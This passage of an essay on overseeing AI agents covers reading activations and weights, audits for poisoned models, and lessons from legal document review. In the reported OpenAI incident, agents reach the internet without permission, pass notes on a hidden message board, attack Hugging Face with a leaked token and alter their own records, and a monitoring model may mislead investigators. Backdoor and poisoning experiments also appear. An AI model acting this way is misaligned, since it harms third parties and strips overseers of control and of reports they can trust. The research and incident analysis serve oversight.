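1. At each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. A fixed matrix, W, turns the final layer's version of the list into a score for every token that the model could write next.
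2. The researchers choose an earlier layer and calculate how a small change to the numbers there would alter the numbers at the final layer, both at the same token and at all later ones. Mathematicians call the resulting grid of effects a Jacobian.
3. They average these grids over a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix, J, for the layer.
4. They multiply an activation, h, by J, apply W as usual and sort the tokens by score.

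In symbols:

```
lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))
```

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The words at the top of the list are the ones the activation tends, on average, to make the model say, now or later. The averaging separates this general tendency from how the model uses the activation in one particular conversation.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through, the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although Claude wrote neither word.

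They also tested whether what the lens showed affected Claude's answers. When they asked Claude to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude gave that answer. They then replaced the soccer component of the activations with a rugby component of equal size, leaving everything else unchanged, and Claude answered "Rugby". Across many categories, swaps like this moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. One could make the same kind of counterfactual edit to an agent's notes, and the results are good evidence that Claude's answers causally depend on what the lens reads.

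The lens can express only a small part of the model's representation of a concept. When the researchers split each representation into the part the lens could express and a remainder, the expressible part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping that part worked in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. So the small readable part has most of the influence over what the model reports about itself.

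But the model also uses the part that the lens can't read. When the researchers asked Claude to continue a passage set in the past, it predicted words in the right tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked directly when the events took place. When they suppressed the readable part, the model could still write fluently and make many routine inferences, though it struggled with more complex reasoning. A bad habit that works as automatically as choosing a tense might never show up in the lens as a word.

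The lens has other limitations. Its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models that had been trained to misbehave. In one that wrote malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". In the other, trained to cater to the biases of the automated graders used in training, it showed "reward" and "bias". Such words would give an overseer good reason to investigate, but she would still have to work out what the trick was, and "bias" could appear in plenty of innocent reasoning.

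### Language models that read raw weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that frontier language models, particularly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could read and write the weights of other networks, sometimes without running them. The post attracted a lot of attention, partly because it suggested that AI systems might inspect other AI systems for hidden problems.

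The networks were small. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* describes the target models as thousands of times smaller than Astra. The kind of access also varied a good deal from one experiment to another:

| Network | Approximate size | What Astra did | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players of simple video games | 17,000 weights | Named the game | Weights as text, with the inputs labelled |
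| Player of the game Breakout | 20,486 weights | Wrote every weight | One reply, no tools |
| Player of the board game Go | 1.5 million weights | Wrote the network | At most 50 runs of a network |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model | 800 million weights | Edited 131,072 weights | Python, and the model's answers to practice problems |

Qwen's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent after Astra changed 0.016 per cent of its weights. According to the Russian-language report *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), 93 per cent of Qwen's answers hit the length limit before the edit because the model kept repeating itself. Astra traced the repetition to two layers and adjusted them, and the share fell to 33.1 per cent. The edit let Qwen use ability it already had. The MIT team also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which seldom got stuck in loops, and found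 no significant improvement in mathematics.

Another of their experiments is closer to what an overseer would want. Given two language models, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which one was sycophantic (flattered its users). It could tell once the researchers let it examine attention patterns, which show the earlier tokens a model draws on as it processes text. As with the older methods, observing a running model revealed something that examining its weights had not.

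Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days trying to reproduce the results. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so the models were getting information from the weights. Smaller models are less reliable. Willison reproduced one of the reading examples with Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop, but in the institute's tests the model named the right game in only 50 of 132 runs.

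The researchers then looked at where the information came from. Each network received its game as a 10-by-10 grid, with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt labelled the channels. Each weight in the first layer therefore corresponds to a known square and kind of object. Training leaves the weights for unused squares small. A few lines of code can plot the rest as a heat map, in which a person can see Breakout's paddle along the bottom row.

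To test whether Astra could do more than read this map, the team trained networks on three games of its own. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a hole and hits the mole by choosing to stay still. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in every run, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In a game about a falling asteroid, it failed to identify the spaceship below as the source of the bullets. Astra recovered where things were but mostly missed what the actions did. If an agent can send emails or payments, an overseer most needs to know about its actions.

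A confident reading can also come from the reader's memory rather than the weights. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 per network, without saying what images they had been trained on. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of vehicle and animal pictures, Claude identified the collection and found the weights that separate vehicles from animals. When Ahmed reordered the network's outputs, Claude still grouped the vehicles correctly, but every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong because it had assigned the names in CIFAR-10's usual order. It also mistook a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57 per cent accuracy for another classifier of animal pictures, and labelled an output "frog" when the feature favouring that output responded most to trees.

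Ahmed concludes that Claude does accurate local arithmetic and fills in the meaning from datasets it remembers. He tested one model, mostly with single runs, and did not test Astra. But his examples show how shared meaning can fail for weights, because Claude found a real pattern in the numbers and attached the wrong word to it.

Marasini and colleagues test a wider range, with 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion weights. On the ten reading tasks, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. The systems did much worse at repairing language models, and none came close to a fix found by ordinary training. The three Claude models also did no better than guessing at whether a skill was missing altogether or only blocked, in which case an edit could restore it. The scores are lower bounds, because any run flagged by the automatic cheating checks counts as zero until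 someone reviews it.

### Weights written to be read

How readable a network is depends partly on how it was made. Astra's Breakout network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights and sets the rest to zero. Goworek and colleagues gave it to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, along with the rules of the game, and asked each to translate it into an ordinary computer program without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The programs showed that the network predicts where the ball will land, moves the paddle there and ignores the bricks. A network that learns the game through reinforcement learning uses nearly all of its weights, most of them small, and has no such plan to recover.

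This suggests that lessons an agent stores in weights could stay fairly legible if a model wrote the changes deliberately. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that frontier models edited weaker ones without conventional training, and that in most runs the researchers could find the main change in the edited weights. The paper concludes that the method "adds legibility, not accuracy".

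This approach has a narrow range so far. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task that nobody can reduce to a few rules, its networks averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.7 per cent from ordinary training. And where a short program can do the job, the program is easier to read than a network that imitates it.

### Searching weights for a planted fault

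Goworek and colleagues also ran an audit. They trained language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them by adding training examples that made a model write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra received two models as plain text, one clean and one poisoned, and had to identify the poisoned one. It could read and write files but could not run code.

When the poison had been mixed in throughout training, Astra picked the right model in all ten runs. When the researchers added it at the end, Astra was right in seven of ten, which is weak evidence that it did better than chance. The researchers attributed the difference to how far each poisoned model's weights were from the clean model's. They had trained the first poisoned model separately from the clean one, so the two differed everywhere, whereas the second was the clean model with small changes spread across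 all its weights. An agent that learned on the job by updating its weights would resemble the second case.

Astra's explanations were poor even when its choice was right. In the easier task, it noticed that a few rare tokens had been trained in one model and looked untouched in the other, and it took them for the trigger. The researchers think these tokens were probably traces of the gibberish. In the harder task, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop early, and it never found the keyword.

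The next test used adapters, files of weight changes that give an existing model new behaviour. They are roughly the closest equivalent in weights to an agent's memory file. The researchers trained two harmless adapters, including one that made the model gloomy and reluctant to help, and two malicious ones, which made it lie or run a scam. When shown one harmless and one malicious adapter, Astra identified the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases but could not say what it did. With adapters that made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help when a keyword appeared, Astra did no better than guessing, and it did not uncover the keyword or the behaviour in any of its 64 runs.

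Auditors with programming tools would probably do better, but Astra had help that a real auditor might lack. It knew that exactly one of the two candidates was bad, and it could compare them. When Biddulph and Carroll's optimiser used written instructions to teach a model to cheat, most of the instructions described the cheat. Astra failed to describe the planted behaviour in any of these weight files.

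### Weights against the six conditions

| Condition | Weights | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Poor | Anyone with the file can print the numbers, but they are not language |
| Coverage | Poor | The file is finite, but nobody knows which parts matter |
| Shared meaning | Poor, improving | Readers supply names that only experiments can confirm |
| Causal dependence | Strong | The program computes every output from the weights |
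| Completeness | Strong, given the input and the program | Together they determine the output |
| Authenticity | Mixed | A changed file is easy to detect, but a poisoned lesson is not |

Atkinson (2024) argues in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture together fully specify its behaviour on every possible input. Language models usually choose among likely tokens at random, so reproducing an output exactly also requires the same random numbers. For an agent, the input includes its notes. If the invoicing agent's weights stay fixed, studying them will not reveal that Acme pays in 45 days, because that fact exists only in the memory file.

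A network's output depends causally on its weights as a whole, but not on every one of them. For example, deleting the neurons that Astra's Breakout network doesn't use would leave the game unchanged. The output is still tied much more firmly to the weights than to a note, because the program can't produce an output without using the weights.

To check a weight file's authenticity, a developer can compute a short fingerprint of it and use that to detect any later change, as she can with a text file. But she can't learn from the fingerprint who influenced the contents. The poisoned models had exactly the weights their training produced, and the fault came from the training examples.

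Text memory is generally easier to read than weights but shows less about what the agent will do. A bookkeeper can read an agent's note "Acme: net 45, not 30" in a second, but she can't tell from it whether the agent will follow it or what else will affect the invoice. If she had the weights, the program and the exact input, she could rerun the job and see what the agent does. But she would learn only about that one invoice, and a model that misbehaves only when the input contains a certain keyword would pass every rerun without that keyword.

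## How much text there is and who reads it

A bookkeeper can read one line of an agent's memory in a second, but an agent that works all day writes a great many lines, and someone has to find the ones that matter. People read slowly, so for most agents another model has to do much of the reading.

### What one person can get through

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies of reading speed covering more than 18,000 participants. He estimates that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and that most fall between 175 and 300. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, so an average reader would need about 52 hours to read it once, and most readers would need between 42 and 71. These figures assume that an agent's records are as easy to read as ordinary non-fiction, so they underestimate the time needed for logs full of code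 and error messages.

The time needed depends heavily on which text the overseer reads. The table shows how long one person would take to read a day's output from the hypothetical agent in *Prosaic Continual Learning* and some larger collections of text.

| Text | Tokens | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| One day's notes from one agent | 10,000 | About half an hour |
| One day's raw records from the same agent | 5 million | 263 hours |
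| A large memory store | 10 million | 525 hours, or 13 working weeks |
| 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each | 1.3 billion | 34 working years |

A small firm with one agent could keep up with its condensed notes. A firm with a hundred such agents would need six or seven people to read them full-time. An overseer would also need the raw records to check the notes, but nobody could keep up with those records, because a single day's worth would take more than six weeks to read.

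The last row is close to a real case, in which three investigators had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts.

### The agents' message board

From May to July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI left one another notes that staff could have read. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report describe how this began during training.

On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in Artifactory, a service OpenAI used to supply its agents with software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its chain of thought shows that it didn't expect this to work. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. According to OpenAI, this kind of communication often began when an agent stored a note as external memory and another agent came across it.

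OpenAI's technical report shows that employees came across the board, or its effects, several times before the agents did serious harm:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software, and found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
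- **5 July.** Heavy use by the agents had crashed Artifactory the night before. The leaders responsible for the response did not know that the board existed or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to clear the board, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a new place in Artifactory to post a request for help. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July, after another security alert.

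Much of the agents' reasoning was easy to understand. One wrote in its chain of thought, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." The messages on the board were harder to follow, because many were strings of abbreviations that took context to interpret. But by the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60 per cent of the messages and files related to the attack. Someone who could interpret them and opened ten at random would almost certainly have come across the attack.

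*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong post, interprets the report as showing that staff saw the board more than once and decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell their superiors. That is consistent with the decision on 27 June not to stop the test. The report doesn't explain what the team did with its observation in May, though OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signs.

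*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said AI companies could analyse their agents' logs, which he called "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI already used models to monitor chains of thought in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It has since estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

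The company made that estimate itself, after it knew what to look for. It also assumed that someone would have acted on the alert, but in June the staff investigated an alert, found the board and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

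OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study risks from AI, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the difficulty of reading so much text. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, so the account of May and June comes only from OpenAI.

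Even finding the relevant text was hard. A copy of the part of Artifactory that held the main board contained about 20 million entries, and only 1.2 million of them belonged to the board. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. After reassembling what they could, the investigators counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

They also needed the transcripts, which recorded what each agent had thought and done. OpenAI first supplied about 80 and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether these were enough, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and asked a model to find each one in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the model could find only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the first 285 transcripts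 contained about 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

For the investigators' final visit, OpenAI searched for every agent in the test that had used the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some duplicating earlier ones. This time the model traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and found the likely author of six more. The investigators concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, though probably much less.

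Most of the transcripts were very long, "often many millions of tokens". Three people couldn't read them in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. By the last visit, OpenAI let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute. Matching that rate would take about 1.3 million people reading at Brysbaert's average speed.

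Wijk and colleagues call their AI readers "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers didn't notice these errors for some time, and they expect that others remain.

The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The model's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another instance suggested that the account might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

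The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them in its analysis. They saw no specific case of this, but were not confident that they would have detected one. The model had taken part in the attack, and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved.

Even the model's analysis of the transcripts ran to well over a thousand pages, which would take a person at least 35 hours to read at 500 words a page. The investigators ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, but for some searches they did not have time to read much of the resulting analysis. Their final report is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers of the report rely on two rounds of selection, first by the model and then by the investigators.

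They believe that a person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors. But they say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

### How a model reads an agent's records

The twelve searches followed roughly this procedure:

1. The investigators chose a kind of behaviour to look for, such as attempts to deceive people.
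2. The model went through every transcript, one context window at a time, and listed the passages that showed the behaviour.
3. It explained each passage and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
4. Another agent read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, looked up some of the surrounding text, and wrote a report.
5. The investigators read some of these reports and checked some of the passages.

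A model can flag passages, summarise them and answer a question with references to the evidence. It can also sort passages into groups so that a person can read a few from each. References make it easier for a person to check what the model found, because she can open the cited passages, but they don't help her find what the model missed.

Researchers describe a search's mistakes using recall and precision. Recall is the share of relevant items that the search finds, so low recall means missed warnings. Precision is the share of the items it finds that are relevant, so low precision means false alarms.

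The length of a text can affect how much a monitor catches. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven models that were nearly perfect at monitoring short agent sessions did barely better than chance on long ones. The thoroughness of the search also matters. When OpenAI looked again for who wrote the 15 messages about the attack, its more detailed search found six authors in the same transcripts where the investigators' model had found three, so the first search had missed at least half of them.

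What a model finds also depends on what it is asked to look for. In one search, the investigators looked for agents communicating outside the main board, but missed a channel that turned up in a search for deleted messages. A general search for deception also missed that some agents had altered their own records, which a search specifically for such changes then found in at least 96 transcripts. An overseer may not think to ask about a kind of misbehaviour she has never seen.

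False alarms often come from text that mentions something without doing it. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) found that a model repeatedly mislabelled passages as applying a criterion when they only discussed it. Similarly, a monitor looking for unapproved invoices might flag an agent's note, "never send an invoice without approval". *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that GPT-4o, an older model, caught many of the errors in a set of summaries partly by marking too much as wrong. The human annotators often disagreed about the errors, so the standard for judging the model was also uncertain.

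When bad behaviour is rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor seldom flags harmless sessions. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions a day, one of them bad, and its monitor catches 90 per cent of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. The monitor will raise about eleven alarms a day, ten of them false, and will miss the bad session about one day in ten. Staff may start to assume that any alarm is false.

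An overseer who knows what wording to look for may not need a language model to find it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined whether agents admitted failure or claimed success in 200 sessions where they had failed at their task. GPT-5 agreed with a human reader in 83.5 per cent of cases, while a much simpler program that searched for patterns in the wording agreed in 91.5 per cent. The comparison may favour the simpler program, because the researchers left out sessions that the program had labelled ambiguous.

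Grouping passages is also easier on a small scale. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) found that simply asking a model to group problems worked well with a small dataset and a strong model, but failed with a weaker model. Building the groups cumulatively was more reliable. The investigators' own classifier was especially bad at distinguishing two kinds of message, so they merged those categories in their chart.

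People make mistakes too, and on some reading tasks they make more than models. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) had GPT-4o and human annotators check summaries of 522 customer-service cases. They judged whether each summary was accurate and included the customer's problem and any promise made to the customer. GPT-4o did better than the annotators on almost every measure when compared with an expert's answers, and it worked about 15 times faster. The task resembles checking an agent's condensed notes against its raw records, although a support case is far shorter than a transcript of millions of tokens.

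Models can also be better at writing summaries. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), human summaries of meetings scored 15.1 out of 100 for including the key facts and 80.8 for being true to the conversation. Overall, they scored lower than summaries by leading models and by the weakest small model. Some of the gap may reflect different ideas about how much a summary should include. But a company can't assume that a person would read more thoroughly than the model they replaced.

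Adding a person to check the model's work does not necessarily provide an independent opinion either. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interview transcripts, and some of them saw a model's suggestions. Those who did worked faster and tended to agree with the model. The model's labels had a precision of only 44 per cent and a recall of 57.7 per cent when compared with those of experts who worked without help. The model is old by current standards, but the tendency to agree with it could be just as much of a problem with a better one. An overseer could guard against this by judging some passages before she sees the model's labels, including passages it did not flag. Lawyers who search large document collections use similar samples to estimate how much a search has missed.

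### Why weights are still harder to search

Optimists about text memory can accept all these errors and still argue that no one can read weights comparably well, however much they spend. Three people used $400,000 in credits and six days on site to produce a dated account of what about 1,200 agents had done. They could quote the agents' reasons for joining the attack, and they concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

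They did this without access to the weights. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model responsible for most of the attack, so the investigators couldn't question it. By contrast, when Goworek and colleagues planted hidden behaviour in small files of weight changes, Astra could not describe the behaviour in any of them.

More money would help people understand text in a way it can't yet help with weights. The investigators improved their results by obtaining more transcripts, asking narrower questions and having the model try again when it failed. A company with ten times their budget could run more searches and pay more people to check them. It could also spend that budget on experiments with a model's weights, but no known method would turn the weights into a comparable account of what the model had learned.

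The investigators had two advantages that many overseers will lack. They already knew about the attack and its targets, so they knew what to search for. A company checking an agent that has caused no known trouble would have to decide what to look for. The investigators could also read the agents' raw chains of thought, which contained much of the clearest evidence. OpenAI's customers get the reasoning only in encrypted form, so they would have less to search.

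## What legal document review shows about searching large text collections

Lawyers had to search large text collections long before AI companies did. A lawsuit can require a company to find the relevant documents among millions that nobody has time to read carefully. Since the 1980s, lawyers and computer scientists have measured how much these searches miss and developed ways to check whether results that look complete actually are.

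### Why lawyers search for an opponent

In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. The side that holds the documents searches them and hands over what it finds, so its opponent can't see what it left out. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) explains that under the federal rules, a lawyer must certify that the response follows a reasonable inquiry, and an incomplete response counts as a failure to respond. But courts limit the search when its burden outweighs its likely benefit.

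Legal document review can take an enormous amount of work. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes a review that began when the US Department of Justice requested documents from Verizon, a telephone company that wanted to buy its rival MCI. A team of 225 lawyers worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months to review 1.6 million items. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 an item, and Verizon handed over 176,440 items.

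### What keyword searches miss

The obvious way to save money is to search for words and read only the documents that come up. Blair and Maron (1985) tested this in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, using nearly 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that a company's lawyers were using to defend a large lawsuit. According to Roitblat and colleagues, the suit was about a San Francisco commuter train that failed to stop at the end of the line.

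The company's two main lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into keyword searches and sent back what they found. The lawyers could ask for as many revised searches as they liked and stopped only when they believed they had more than 75 per cent of the relevant documents, the share they considered essential to the defence.

Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2 per cent of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have contained very few relevant ones. They instead sampled the parts of the collection where they most expected to find missed documents. They gave these samples to the lawyers without saying where the documents came from.

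The 40 searches that Blair and Maron scored found, on average, 20 per cent of the relevant documents, and only one reached 75 per cent. The true figures may be lower, because the researchers didn't check the whole collection for relevant documents that the searches had missed.

To see how the lawyers could be so wrong, suppose that 1,000 documents in the collection were relevant to a request. A search with the average results would go like this:

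| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 200 | 53 | 253 |
| Not found | 800 | about 38,900 | about 39,700 |

Recall is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20 per cent. Precision is 200 ÷ 253, or 79 per cent. A lawyer who opened the 253 documents would see that most of them were useful and might conclude that the search was working well. She would have no reason to notice the other 800. In other words, she can observe precision just by reading her results, but she can't observe recall without reading something the search rejected. (Blair and Maron checked whether high precision had in fact made the lawyers easier to satisfy. They found a small difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant.)

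Other people also overestimate how much their searches find. Grossman and Cormack cite an experiment in which most participants thought they had found between 51 and 60 per cent of the relevant documents, when they had found 7 per cent on average.

The searches failed mainly because nobody could guess all the words people had used. The lawyers searched for "accident", but many documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". People who might have been to blame tended to choose the milder words. One key phrase, "trap correction", appeared elsewhere as "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours searching for these alternatives, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

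A searcher who gets too many results usually adds another required word, which makes recall worse. Blair and Maron illustrate this with invented probabilities. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that she thinks of a certain word, and a 70 per cent chance that a relevant document contains it. For a second word, the chances are 50 and 60 per cent. If the chances are independent, a search that requires both words finds a given relevant document with probability:

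```
0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126
```

That is about one in eight, compared with 42 per cent for the first word alone. With five required words and a 50 per cent chance at every step, the search would find about one relevant document in a thousand.

Gerard Salton, a pioneer of computer search, objected that the paralegals could have found more by using broader searches or the system's ranking tools, though they would have had to read more irrelevant documents. He was probably right that they could have found more. But searches for some single words returned over 10,000 documents, a quarter of the collection, and the lawyers didn't think they needed to look further.

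### Labelling, ranking and labelling again

Technology-assisted review, which lawyers also call predictive coding, makes the searcher less dependent on guessing words. A typical version works as follows:

1. Reviewers who understand the case label some documents as relevant or irrelevant.
2. A program called a classifier learns from the labels which words and combinations of words tend to occur in relevant documents.
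3. The classifier scores the remaining documents and ranks them, with the most promising at the top.
4. Reviewers read the top of the ranking and label what they find.
5. The classifier learns from the new labels and ranks the rest again.
6. The cycle repeats until the review meets a stopping test. For example, the latest batches may contain almost nothing relevant, or a sample may suggest that recall is high enough.

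This could have helped with the trap corrections. Once a reviewer labelled one document about the "wire warp" as relevant, the classifier would have ranked other documents that used the phrase higher. But a relevant document that shares no vocabulary with any labelled example may still stay at the bottom.

A team at the University of Waterloo used this approach in a 2009 test on 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Its classifier was originally a spam filter. For four requests, the team labelled about 12,500 documents found by keyword search, then about 50,000 that the classifier ranked highly. The reviewers spent about three seconds on each ranked document, and all the labelling took 118 hours.

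### Whose labels count as correct

Measuring recall requires someone to decide which documents are relevant, and reviewers disagree about this more than most lawyers expected. Roitblat and colleagues took 5,000 random documents from the Verizon review and had two teams of experienced reviewers each label them again. The teams agreed with the original lawyers on 76 and 72 per cent of the documents, and with each other on 70 per cent.

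Even these figures overstate how well reviewers agreed about which documents were relevant, because most of the documents were irrelevant. A reviewer who marked every document irrelevant would have agreed with the original lawyers 90 per cent of the time. Of the 488 documents that the original lawyers had called relevant, one team picked out 238 and the other 263. Of the 2,067 documents that at least one team called relevant, only 580 were called relevant by both. Barnett and Godjevac found a similar pattern with seven groups of reviewers, who all agreed on 43 per cent of the documents but unanimously called only 9 per cent relevant.

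Because of these disagreements, any recall figure depends on whose labels a researcher treats as correct. In the Verizon study, a senior lawyer (Oot, one of the study's co-authors) settled disagreements between the two new teams. Grossman and Cormack calculate that one team's recall was 77 per cent measured against the settled labels, but 49 per cent against the original ones.

Researchers dispute the cause of this inconsistency. In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack attribute it mainly to human error, such as fatigue or misreading. But e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) notes that other researchers think relevance is inherently fuzzy. An overseer could reduce errors by having a second person read the same documents, but if her readers disagree about what counts as relevant, she needs to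 give them a clearer definition.

In Blair and Maron's study, the lawyers were almost perfectly consistent when they unknowingly judged the same documents more than once. They had written the requests and knew what they wanted. This suggests that whoever decides what an agent must not do should also label some of its records.

### Assisted review against manual review

Roitblat and colleagues also gave the Verizon documents to two companies with automated systems. The systems found about the same share of the documents originally labeled relevant as the human teams did, with somewhat higher precision. Roitblat and colleagues concluded that machine classification was no less accurate than review by a human team. Grossman and Cormack considered the comparison inconclusive because the original labels were so unreliable and the result changed so much depending on which labels were used.

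Their own comparison used the Enron test, part of an annual series called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The organisers had written seven mock requests for documents. Law students and professional reviewers labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request, the competing teams could appeal against those labels, and a senior lawyer decided the appeals. Grossman and Cormack used the results to estimate how well the human reviewers would have done if they had read the whole collection. They compared this with what Waterloo and H5, a legal search company, had achieved with assisted review:

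| Subject of request | Recall, assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
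| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The assisted reviews were much more precise on average, even though reviewers read only 1.9 per cent of the documents. Their recall was far higher on the requests about forecasts and document destruction, but there was no significant difference in recall on the other three requests or on average.

Many of the human errors were clear-cut. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed and judged only 4 per cent of them debatable. One reviewer, looking for documents about document destruction, rejected an email that said "I'll be shredding 'till 11am".

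For this comparison, Grossman and Cormack chose the two of the 2009 test's eleven teams that they thought most likely to show an advantage for assisted review. Cormack had also worked on Waterloo's entry. So the study shows that a good assisted review can beat an ordinary manual one, but it gives little evidence of how the average assisted review would do. Others have reanalysed the same data, and a commentator concluded from one reanalysis that human review was better than machine review and that the quality of the reviewers mattered most. OrcaTec (2012), the blog of a company where Roitblat worked, disputes those conclusions.

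In *Humans Against the Machines* (2020), Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues make a broader criticism, arguing that neither the Verizon study nor the Enron study shows that predictive coding is better than people. They are lawyers and consultants who use predictive coding in almost all of their own cases. One problem is that the assisted reviews also relied on people. At Waterloo, for instance, a person had looked at every document the team handed over. Keeling and colleagues also conclude from new data that predictive coding can't reliably find the key documents that lawyers use at trial. Grossman and Cormack responded that the article contained a "material error", which Keeling and colleagues denied in a second article, also called *Humans Against the Machines*.

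Whoever is right about that data, the objection points to a weakness in recall. Recall counts every relevant document equally, so a search could find 95 per cent of them and miss the one that decides the case.

### How courts came to accept it

An American court first approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case with about three million emails to search. Judge Andrew Peck cited both the Verizon and Enron studies. He compared the method with keyword searches and with manual review, which would have cost too much, and did not require it to be perfect.

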